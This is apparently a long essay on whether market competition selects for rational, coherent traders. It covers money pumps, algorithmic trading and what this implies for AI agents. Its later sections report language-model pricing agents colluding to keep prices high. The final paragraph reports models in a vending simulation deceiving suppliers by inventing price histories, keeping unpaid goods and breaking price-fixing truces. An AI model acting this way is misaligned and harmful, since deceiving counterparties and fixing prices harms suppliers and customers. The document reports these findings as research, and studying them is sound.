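If total output is certain, the ambiguity-averse trader survives. Suppose wet years ruin one farmer's crop and dry years ruin another's, but their combined harvest never changes. They can split it so that each gets a fixed amount every year. The odds of a wet year then no longer matter to the ambiguity-averse farmer, who trades like someone who knows them. Ambiguity aversion therefore has no separate effect on prices.

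In Condie's model, the expected-utility maximizer knows the true odds and the ambiguity-averse investor doesn't, so ignorance rather than ambiguity aversion might explain why the second vanishes. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2014), in *Survival with ambiguity*, gave both the same information. In their model, chance first determines the odds and then the outcome. Everyone knows how likely each set of odds is, but nobody can see or bet on which one applies. If the same odds apply forever, traders learn them, and ambiguity aversion stops mattering. If the odds keep changing and total output is uncertain, ambiguity aversion distorts a trader's choices in two ways, which an earlier version of the paper (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2012) separated.

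Suppose the chance of a good harvest is 90 percent in half of all years and 10 percent in the rest, in no predictable order. Given what a trader owns, next year is worth 9 units of utility at the favorable odds and 4 at the unfavorable ones. An expected-utility maximizer would average these to get 6.5. An ambiguity-averse trader might instead average their square roots, 3 and 2, to get 2.5, and then square that to get 6.25. A small increase in utility at the unfavorable odds would raise this trader's valuation by 0.625 times its size, and one at the favorable odds by 0.417 times. Either increase would raise the expected-utility maximizer's valuation by 0.5 times its size.

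She therefore acts as if the unfavorable odds applied 60 percent of the time, which lowers the apparent chance of a good harvest from 50 to 42 percent and reduces her survival index by about 0.013. But her two weights add up to 1.042 instead of 1, so she gives next year about 4 percent more weight and saves more, which raises her index by about 0.041. If every year were like this one, she would gradually take over the market.

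She saves more only if her aversion to ambiguity weakens as her prospects improve. Guerdjikova and Sciubba proved that if this aversion weakens fast enough, and ambiguity is large and persistent, such traders drive out expected-utility maximizers who have correct beliefs. Traders whose aversion stays constant or strengthens survive only if total output is certain. A market can therefore select against coherent traders even when their beliefs are correct.

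### Traders who hate losses

A loss-averse person feels a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices* (Easley and Yang, 2015), two kinds of investor can hold a safe bond or a risky stock, and both know the true odds. One cares only about consumption. The other also enjoys each dollar by which the stock beats the bond, and suffers more from each dollar by which it falls short, typically 2.25 times as much. Suppose the stock is equally likely to beat the bond by $4 or fall short by $2. It beats the bond by $1 on average, but the loss-averse investor's enjoyment and suffering average (4 − 2.25 × 2)/2, or −0.25, so that investor may avoid the stock.

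An investor with logarithmic utility follows the Kelly rule, and loss-averse investors vanish if their holdings are further from that rule than other investors' holdings are. Most people already hold less stock than they would under the Kelly rule, so loss aversion usually moves them further from it. But when Easley and Yang modeled investors who feel gains and losses equally strongly, this extra concern with gains and losses encouraged them to take more risk. They then gained wealth in a market where the other investors were too cautious, although their preferences were no more standard than those of loss-averse investors.

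This kind of selection acts on caution rather than inconsistency. A consistent investor who disliked risk more than others but saved just as much would also become poorer relative to them. In the earlier example of shares and a safe asset, someone who kept a quarter of their money in shares instead of half would typically beat the safe asset by about 1.4 percentage points a year instead of 2.5. They would still make money, whereas the victim of a money pump is certain to lose it. Kogan and colleagues similarly found that preferences shaped by habit affect survival only by changing people's attitudes to risk.

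Loss-averse investors lose their share of wealth slowly. In Easley and Yang's simulations with realistic loss aversion, they typically still have more than half of their initial share after 100 years. Their effect on prices can fade sooner, because they may stop buying stock. In one simulation, they start with 90 percent of the wealth, and the average return on stock over bonds has to be about seven times what it would be without them. After 50 years, it typically has to be only 3.4 times as high as without them. But if their discount factor is 2 percent higher than the other investors', they can take over the market.

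### How competition stops a money pump

A money pump should put much stronger pressure on people to be consistent, but someone has to operate it. Suppose Maya has a ticket for a film this Saturday. On Monday, she would pay $8 to swap it for a ticket to a concert the following Saturday. When Saturday comes, she wants to go out that night and would pay $12 to swap back. If there is only one ticket dealer, he can charge her both amounts, and she ends up with her original ticket and $20 less.

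Now suppose a second dealer opens next door. Both tickets have the same resale price, so a swap costs a dealer nothing. If one charges $8, the other can win Maya's business by charging $7, and they keep undercutting each other until swaps are free. Maya still changes her mind twice, but she loses no money.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that this protection extends to many kinds of inconsistent preferences. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. As in the example, people trading at competitive prices exchange things of equal market value, so they can't end up with less of one thing and no more of anything else.

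The theorem assumes that people's enjoyment of consumption at one time doesn't depend on what they consume at other times. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that consumers whose tastes change are in general vulnerable to money pumps, and proposes a different condition that would protect them.

Trading costs also weaken the protection. If each swap costs a dealer $1, Maya loses $2 even when dealers compete. But if she foresaw on Monday that she would swap back on Saturday, she would keep the film ticket and lose nothing. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, sure losses are plausible only if people wrongly predict their own behavior.

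This weakens the argument that markets make people coherent, because competition between dealers removes the losses that were supposed to teach Maya to be consistent or reduce her wealth. The absence of money pumps in competitive markets is also no evidence that people's preferences are consistent. Maya's inconsistency still affects what she does, since on Monday she had planned to go to the concert.

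### Contracts for customers who misjudge themselves

Competition protects Maya because she sees the full price of each swap when she chooses a dealer. But the cost of many real contracts depends on what the customer does later. Suppose a gym charges $70 a month for unlimited visits, or $10 for a single visit. A customer who expects to go eight times a month chooses the monthly contract, which seems to save $10. If she goes only four times, she pays $30 more than she would have paid for single visits. A rival that offered single visits for $9 wouldn't attract her, because she would expect to pay $72.

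In a 2006 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found this pattern in the records of three American health clubs. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. People who canceled typically waited more than two months after their last visit to do so. Some members may have chosen the monthly contract to encourage themselves to exercise, but that doesn't explain the delay in canceling.

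In a 2004 paper, DellaVigna and Malmendier showed that firms design contracts around such mistakes even under perfect competition. Competition lowers the total price until firms earn no excess profit, but the contracts still suit how customers expect to behave better than how they actually behave.

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in 2006 why an honest rival may not fix the problem. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and half the guests don't think about parking until they arrive. The hotel makes $40 from parking on each of them. The other half park elsewhere, which costs them an extra $5. Competition lowers the price of a room to $80, because the hotel earns an average of $20 per room from parking, which covers its $20 loss on the room itself.

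A rival might advertise rooms for $100 with parking at cost, and warn people about other hotels' fees. But anyone who heeds the warning can book an $80 room at one of them and park elsewhere, for a total of $85. The rival would pay to educate customers and then lose them. Competition eliminates the hotels' excess profit, but careless guests keep subsidizing careful ones.

A market can also exploit people without any firm planning it. In a 2008 paper on money pumps in markets, Ran Spiegler and Ariel Rubinstein considered people who decide whether to buy a gamble by asking one previous buyer how it went. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one in ten chance of paying $5, so it is worth 50 cents on average. One person in ten will ask a winner and buy a ticket. Spiegler and Rubinstein showed that such people can keep up speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Their mistake is to rely on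 an anecdote, so consistent preferences alone would not protect them.

### The cost of inconsistency at the supermarket

To measure how much money someone could extract from ordinary shoppers, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, developed a money pump index. Suppose a household buys basket x at prices p, and basket x′ at prices p′. If it could have bought the other basket for less both times, its choices are inconsistent. The index is the total it could have saved, divided by the total it spent:

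[(cost of x at p − cost of x′ at p) + (cost of x′ at p′ − cost of x at p′)] / (cost of x at p + cost of x′ at p′).

Suppose coffee costs $3 and tea costs $2, and a household buys six packs of coffee and four of tea for $26. The next month, the prices swap, and it buys four packs of coffee and six of tea, again for $26. Each month, the other basket would have cost $24. If prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket for $24 and sell it to the household for $26 the following month. The trader would make $4 on sales of $52, so the index is 7.7 percent.

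Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern city. They grouped the purchases into four-week periods to reduce the effect of stockpiling. About 80 percent of the households (396) made inconsistent choices at least once. The average index was about 6 percent, or $12.80 on typical food spending of $213 a month. The index covers only the periods in which a household's choices conflicted, so the average doesn't mean that households wasted 6 percent of their food budgets. Older, poorer and less educated households had higher scores.

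Even these small inconsistencies may not be real. The data recorded shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they used coupons. Price errors about as large as the variation in coupon discounts could explain every violation. The statistical test tends to miss real inconsistencies, but even when the researchers assumed errors only a fifth as large, it rejected consistency for only about 5 percent of the violations.

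They also simulated households that divided their budgets at random, and only three or four out of 494 made inconsistent choices. The random households passed the test more often than real ones, probably because, as Becker argued, they tend to buy less of whatever becomes more expensive. A low score on the index therefore shows that little money can be extracted from a household, but it is little evidence of how carefully the household chooses.

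Echenique and colleagues describe the trader who would collect this money as fictional. To collect it, a supermarket would have to predict each household's inconsistencies, charge it different prices, and keep it from shopping elsewhere. Without such a trader, ordinary shoppers are under little pressure to become consistent. The pressure is stronger on people who sign contracts based on wrong predictions about themselves, because they do lose money and competition doesn't return it. But they can usually afford the loss, and firms that profit from the mistake have little reason to point it out. A gym member sees only the same charge every month, which is much less feedback than subjects got in Chu and Chu's laboratory money pumps.

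## Whether algorithmic trading made markets more rational

Financial firms have more to lose from bad decisions than shoppers or gym members do, and many have replaced their human traders with software. People on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades until the early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Trading is now almost entirely electronic. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to trade, how much and at what price. High-frequency traders use the fastest programs and often hold a position for only seconds.

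Trading programs don't get tired, panic or take breaks. If human weakness keeps markets from working as textbooks describe, markets should have moved closer to the textbook description as programs took over. That could mean fewer arbitrage opportunities, faster reactions to news, fewer patterns that predict returns, or fewer bubbles, and a market can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. In 1985, the economist Lawrence Summers joked about "ketchup economists" who find that a two-quart bottle always costs twice as much as a one-quart bottle and conclude that the ketchup market is efficient, even though both bottles could be far overpriced.

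### Currencies that have to agree

Suppose a euro buys $1.20 and a dollar buys 100 yen. A euro should then buy 120 yen. If it buys 120.06, a trader can turn €1,000,000 into 120,060,000 yen, the yen into $1,200,600, and the dollars into €1,000,500. This is triangular arbitrage, and a computer can check for it many times a second.

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) studied trading between banks in these three currencies and found that such opportunities became rarer as algorithmic trading grew. Exchange rates also became harder to predict from their movements a moment earlier. The programs' strategies were highly correlated, which might have made the market less stable, but Chaboud and colleagues found no harm to market quality on average.

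Economists disagree about how trading programs made arbitrage opportunities rarer. Chaboud and colleagues linked the drop mainly to computers accepting other traders' offers, as an arbitrageur would. Mahmoodzadeh and Tseng (2019), in *Spot Arbitrage in FX Market and Algorithmic Trading*, attributed it instead to the way programs post their own offers to buy and sell. They concluded that the programs did not find and exploit mispriced currencies, and that competition among the programs even created some of the arbitrage opportunities.

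An earlier draft of *Rise of the Machines*, which covered 2003 to 2007, found that human trades still explained more of the variation in exchange rates than computer trades did. Chaboud and colleagues inferred that humans were the better-informed traders. Computers kept the three exchange rates consistent with one another, but human trades did more to set their levels.

### Cheaper trades and smaller errors

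Until 2003, specialists at the New York Stock Exchange entered the best available prices by hand. The exchange then automated this task for a few stocks at a time, which made algorithmic trading easier in some stocks before others. In *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used this timing to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market. They found that algorithms narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies.

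If a share costs $50.06 to buy and sells for $50.00, someone who buys it and immediately sells it loses 6 cents. If the gap shrinks to 2 cents, so does the loss. A smaller gap saves investors money, but it also weakens one of the forces that drive mistaken traders out of the market. The most active households in Barber and Odean's study fell behind mainly because of trading costs, so cheaper trading would have let them keep more of their money and stay in the market longer.

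High-frequency traders also seem to correct prices. Suppose a fund has to sell quickly and pushes a share from $50 to $49.90, although nothing about the company has changed. A trader who buys at $49.90 helps the price recover. If the price fell because of bad news, a trader who sells helps it reach its new level. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, found that high-frequency traders did both, even on the most volatile days. But those trades predicted prices only a few seconds ahead. A trader who closes every position within a minute can do little to correct a gap that lasts for years, like the one between Royal Dutch and Shell.

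### Faster reactions and less research

Most American companies announce their earnings when the stock exchange is closed, but some trading continues. If this market is efficient, the share price should jump as soon as the announcement appears. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, found that it almost always does, and that the news often moves other companies' shares too. After 2016, the returns from trading on an announcement after its release were consistent with an efficient market.

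A large jump can also mean that the price contained little information beforehand. Suppose an analyst spends weeks studying a retailer, concludes that its earnings will be good, and starts buying shares in small batches. If programs detect the pattern and buy ahead of her, the price rises before she has bought much. She then earns less from her research, so she may not do it next time, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

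Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, examined 54,879 quarterly records of individual stocks. An increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading was associated with 9 to 13 percent less information in prices before scheduled announcements, and the effect appeared as early as a month ahead. In an experiment, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, increased the minimum price step for a random selection of stocks. Algorithmic trading in those stocks fell, and their prices anticipated the next earnings better. Algorithms therefore seem to speed up the use of public news while reducing the reward for finding information before it is public.

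### What happens to a pattern after publication

Economists have found many characteristics that predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to the company's book value. Each pattern could be a coincidence, a reward for risk, or a mistake by investors. A coincidence should disappear as soon as the period studied ends. A reward for risk should survive publication, because investors who read about it will still dislike the risk. If investors are making a mistake, readers of the research should trade against it, and the pattern should weaken after publication.

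McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. Over the periods covered by the original studies, this earned an average of 0.582 percent a month. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

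Coincidence can explain at most the 26 percent drop before publication, since some traders had probably already seen the research. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the research. After publication, short sellers bet more against the shares that a predictor marked as overpriced. The remaining return was about 0.245 percent a month, or nearly 3 percent a year, before trading costs. It was higher in stocks that were risky or expensive to trade, as the theory of limited arbitrage predicts.

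The study measured the effect of publication, so it can't show how much of the decline is due to computers. People could have made the same trades by hand, though ranking thousands of shares every month is much easier with software. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, repeated the test with 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Traders in other countries can read the same journals and buy the same computers, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to arbitrage keep markets separate, so knowing about a mistake may not be enough to remove it.

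Funds that trade on the same published patterns also become vulnerable to one another. McLean and Pontiff found that once a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors. In August 2007, several computerized stock funds lost large amounts within days, although the market as a whole barely moved. Khandani and Lo reconstructed a typical strategy and calculated that, without borrowed money, it lost almost 7 percent in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. They think that one large fund had to sell quickly, which hurt others with similar holdings and made them sell too. This resembles Shleifer and Vishny's model, except that programs chose the trades.

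### A race that competition doesn't end

Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures on the S&P 500 index, while traders in New York buy and sell shares in a fund that holds the same 500 companies. When one price moves, the other should follow, and a trader who is fast enough can profit from the delay. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had made traders faster, but the typical profit per opportunity stayed about the same.

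This happens because exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at $100.00 when a price change in Chicago makes it worth $100.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer, and nine other firms try to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer is first only one time in ten and otherwise loses 5 cents. The dealer has to charge ordinary investors more to recover these losses. Any firm that becomes slightly faster will win more often, so the others also have to spend money on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks built a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

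Losers of these races don't appear in ordinary market data, because their orders fail. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including those for failed orders, so they could see who had tried. In autumn 2015, the average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82 percent of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, which adds up to roughly £1,000 a day per stock, but races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares.

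Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races between high-speed traders would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. The races cost little per trade, and trading is still much cheaper than it was before computers. Each firm is behaving sensibly, but together they spend a great deal to learn something a few microseconds before everyone else.

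Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then holding an auction. In our example, the dealer would usually have time to cancel. If not, the nine firms would compete on price instead of speed and bid the price up to about $100.05, so the dealer would lose almost nothing. As in Gode and Sunder's auctions, the rules may affect the outcome more than the traders' abilities do.

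### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American stock indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces the fall to a fund company's program for selling 75,000 stock index futures. The program's rule was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (quoted in Mother Jones 2010).

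Such a rule works well if high volume means that there are many buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But if high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts among themselves and volume triples, the program will sell 2,700, although nobody new wants to buy. The regulators described roughly this situation. During 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

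As futures fell, arbitrageurs bought them and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. This kept the two prices consistent, as arbitrage is supposed to do, and so spread the pricing error from futures to shares. Futures stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with large orders he never meant to fill, and US authorities accused him of contributing to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of others. It also found that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The selling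 program applied a sensible rule in conditions that its designers apparently hadn't considered.

### GameStop

In January 2021, small investors encouraged one another on social media to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game stores. The number of accounts trading the shares daily rose from under 10,000 to almost 900,000, and the price rose about 2,700 percent between January 8 and January 28, according to Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*. By the end of the first week of February, the price had fallen over 86 percent from its peak.

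Many funds had shorted the shares, and some of the buying came from a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back and so pushes the price up further. The SEC's staff concluded that such buying was a small part of the total. Fortune (2021) quotes their finding that "it was the positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover," that sustained the rise.

Algorithms had dominated American stock trading for more than a decade by January 2021, but they did not prevent the GameStop bubble. Betting against it meant holding a short position for days or weeks while the price might double again. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had shorted GameStop, lost 53 percent of its value that month. High-frequency traders avoid such risks by holding shares only briefly. Computers have made mispricings easier to find without reducing the risk of holding a position until other investors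 change their minds.

### Programs that learn not to compete

The programs described so far mostly follow rules that people wrote, but others use reinforcement learning, which means they try different actions and repeat those that earn rewards. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and two colleagues tested such programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Each program set a price for one firm in a simulated market and kept a score for every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest score, sometimes experimented, and adjusted the scores based on its profits.

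With two firms, the programs typically earned most of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

Suppose each of two shops earns $10 a day when both charge a high price and $6 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $14 that day. If the rival responds with three days of low prices, the first shop earns 14 + 6 + 6 + 6 = $32 over four days instead of $40. A pricing program that has encountered this response learns to keep its price high.

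The programs in this study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market where nothing else changed, and real firms can't wait that long. But Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found some evidence in real prices when they studied German gas stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

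Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, several programs receive information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily, the price quickly reveals that information and little profit remains. The programs often learned to trade lightly, which kept their profits high and made the price less informative.

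The programs colluded in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded too much, and it retaliated, as in Calvano and colleagues' market. When there was too much random trading to detect this, the programs colluded because they all made the same mistake of scoring heavy trading too low. Suppose heavy trading earns $10 on average and light trading earns $8, and a program has scored both correctly. Then heavy trading happens to lose $30. If each new result counts for a tenth of the score, the score falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = $6. The program switches to light trading, so the score may never be corrected. An unusually good result would have made the score too high, but the program would have kept trading heavily, and later results would have corrected it. Errors that discourage heavy trading therefore last longer than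 errors that encourage it.

Competition should be able to break this second form of collusion, because a program that kept experimenting would find that heavy trading pays. That is less likely if most firms use similar software. Under either form of collusion, more profitable programs made the market less efficient.

### AI in live markets

Evidence from real markets is still thin, because most trading firms keep their methods secret. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* examined how share prices move after the Federal Reserve publishes its meeting minutes, which are too long for anyone to read in seconds. It found that since modern language models first appeared in 2017, price changes in the first 15 seconds had become a better guide to the direction of prices after 15 minutes. This is consistent with programs now reading the Fed's minutes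 well, but other trading technology also improved during those years.

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found a better test in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, which uses ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell during the outages, especially in companies that had just released news, so some investors were evidently relying on the chatbot to interpret it. Prices also showed signs that informed trading had declined. The shares whose trading depended most on ChatGPT later had more informative prices, which suggests the chatbot was helping investors rather than just encouraging them to trade.

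If language models make investors better at using news, the profit from using the models should shrink as more investors adopt them. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked GPT-4 to judge whether headlines published after its training were good or bad for a company. Its answers predicted how the share price would drift afterward, mainly for small companies and bad news. The returns from trading on its answers declined as language models became more common, much as the returns McLean and Pontiff studied declined after research about them was published.

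Regulators worry more about many firms relying on similar models. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such firms might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It added that a program might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. The committee did not report that either had happened.

Language models that trade on their own have not performed very consistently so far. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six leading models the same data and instructions, and $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost heavily, with GPT-5 losing more than 60 percent. Because the models could borrow to increase their bets, two weeks is too short to distinguish skill from luck.

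## What the economic record implies for AI agents

The six language models in Nof1's contest had the same data and instructions, yet their results differed widely. Some AI researchers would expect such differences to shrink. They argue that agents that choose inconsistently will lose money, and developers and customers will correct or drop them, leaving agents that behave more and more like expected-utility maximizers. If so, an agent with a harmful goal would eventually pursue it efficiently.

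### The debate about coherent AI

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He thought that a system able to rewrite itself would see that inconsistent preferences waste its resources, and would turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer. This version of the argument doesn't depend on pressure from competitors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital that spends $1 million on an operation that saves one patient, but refuses to spend $100,000 on equipment that would save another. If it could buy ten such pieces of equipment instead, it would save ten patients for the same money. To rule out all such improvements, the hospital has to put the same dollar value on a life in every decision, as an agent with a single utility function would. Nobody is exploiting the hospital, so competition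 between dealers, which protected Maya from a money pump, would not prevent this loss.

Katja Grace makes a weaker claim, that such losses push agents toward coherence. The push may be too weak to make them fully coherent.

Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid every sure loss without maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers a $110 voucher to a $100 voucher for the same shop, but has no preference between either voucher and a concert ticket. It might swap the $110 voucher for the ticket, then the ticket for the $100 voucher, and end up $10 worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Yet no utility function fits its preferences, because the ticket would need the same utility as each voucher, and the $110 voucher would need a higher utility than the $100 voucher.

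John Wentworth pointed out in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a whole market can avoid being exploited without acting on a single utility function. Suppose Ana and Ben share an investment account and each can veto any trade. Every trade they accept suits both of them, so nobody can lead them through a cycle of trades that leaves them worse off. But their final holdings depend on what they started with, and no single utility function explains their choices.

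Wentworth and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such a group has a reason to become more coherent. Suppose one trade would raise Ana's utility by 10 and lower Ben's by 2, while another would raise Ben's by 10 and lower Ana's by 2. If each can veto the trade that hurts them, neither trade happens. If they agree in advance to accept both, each gains 8, and the pair starts to act as if it maximized the sum of their utilities. This reply works only if the group's members can make such agreements and keep them.

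### When the competitors are software

In the economic cases, selection depended on practical conditions, and several of these are different for AI agents. Selection works only if successful behavior persists and spreads. A company can run 10,000 exact copies of a program within a day, whereas bakers copy one another's recipes imperfectly. Customers can also switch to a successful program at once, so it can gain market share without reinvesting its profits for decades. In both respects, selection should be stronger among AI agents than among firms.

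Exact copying also leaves less variation for competition to select from. If most firms rent the same few models, an error that all the models share won't put any of those firms at a disadvantage, just as uniform pricing has lasted among retail chains, nearly all of which use it. Firms can still give a model different instructions, memory and tools, so competition is between whole setups rather than between models alone.

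Copies of an AI agent speed up learning if their experiences are independent. A thousand copies haggling over a thousand sofas produce a thousand results in a day, but if they all hold the same stock index for a year, they get the same return and produce only one result. An agent that overestimates stock returns by 2 percentage points could therefore keep making that mistake for about as long as a human investor would.

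Errors in software are also more profitable to exploit. Suppose a trader has to spend $500 on experiments to find a pair of offers that tricks a shopping agent out of 20 cents. That would be pointless for one household, but if a million households use the same agent, the trick is worth $200,000. A program can search for such tricks continuously, and it doesn't matter if most attempts fail. But once the developer notices, it can correct every copy. Exploitation could therefore make agents coherent much faster than it would people, though it would correct only the errors that somebody finds worth exploiting.

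Market selection also depends on who bears the loss. The theorems about long-run survival apply to traders who reinvest their own wealth, whereas most AI agents spend someone else's money. If a shopping agent overpays, its user loses money, and the agent keeps running until the user or the developer notices. A developer with a strong brand or patient investors can also keep offering an agent that loses money.

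Developers choose which models to release, and they care about safety, coding ability and ease of use as well as trading profit. They also replace their models every few months, so an agent that did well against its rivals in spring may face different ones by autumn.

Even strong selection for profit favors consistency only if inconsistency loses money. An agent could also earn more by negotiating better, deceiving suppliers or keeping prices high.

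### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Suppose two shops sell identical goods that cost them $1 each, customers will pay up to $10, and the cheaper shop gets every sale. If both charge $10, they share a profit of $9 per customer. Either could take nearly all of that profit by charging $9.90, so in theory they undercut each other until the price is close to $1.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets of this kind. Conventional learning programs mostly ended up with prices close to cost, but those that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 rounds. Language models adapted much faster, and their final prices depended on the setup. They could keep prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full record of both sellers' prices. When they instead saw a summary of their own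 results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds, their prices moved toward cost if they were competing with each other.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the features one at a time in a similar market. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history had the largest effects. Whether the agent chose a single price or a mix made little difference. Both setups used the same broad class of models, so we can infer little from a market's prices about the kind of model that sets them. The experiment supports the same claim about outcomes as Gode and Sunder's random traders, because the rules and the available information accounted for much of the outcome.

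Agents that kept prices high often reasoned in their notes that undercutting would lead the rival to cut its own price later. A patient profit maximizer might reason the same way, so high prices are not evidence that the agents chose badly. Selection for profit could therefore make agents more coherent while making the market less efficient.

Which agent earns more depends on its rivals. Against four conventional programs, the agents that saw summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting programs that were still learning. The high-price setup did badly against a program that used its rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. That program priced just below the language model and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds.

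Bichler and colleagues also found a simple rule that closely reproduced the prices set by the agents that saw summaries. The rule mostly repeats its recent prices, gives more weight to those that have been profitable, and rarely tries higher ones. It has no model of the rival and can lose steadily against some sequences of prices. Since a rule without any plan gets similar results, the language models' success is weak evidence for the claim about their inner workings. Just as a billiard player's good shots don't prove that he calculates angles, the match doesn't prove that the models follow this rule internally.

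Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models quickly reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected prices, and concern about price wars was part of the reason. Language models also don't need the long training that Calvano and colleagues' programs did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that those programs might also be easy for competitors to exploit.

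### Simulated vending machines

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, and its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs says the test measures coherence, but by that it means staying on task for a long time. A model could score well even if it ranked its suppliers inconsistently, as long as the inconsistency cost it little.

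In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported these results for three new models, each of which started its solo runs with $500:

| | Alone | Competing at the same location |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, averaged about $15,500 when it ran alone. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, so Astra missed about three-quarters of that. Each model made less on average when it competed, but all three still finished with thousands of dollars, so missing large profits did not put them out of business.

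The results also suggest that traits other than consistency can raise profits. All three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Real suppliers could refuse further deliveries or sue, so these tactics may earn more in a simulation than in business. We can't tell from the final balances how much the deception contributed to them.

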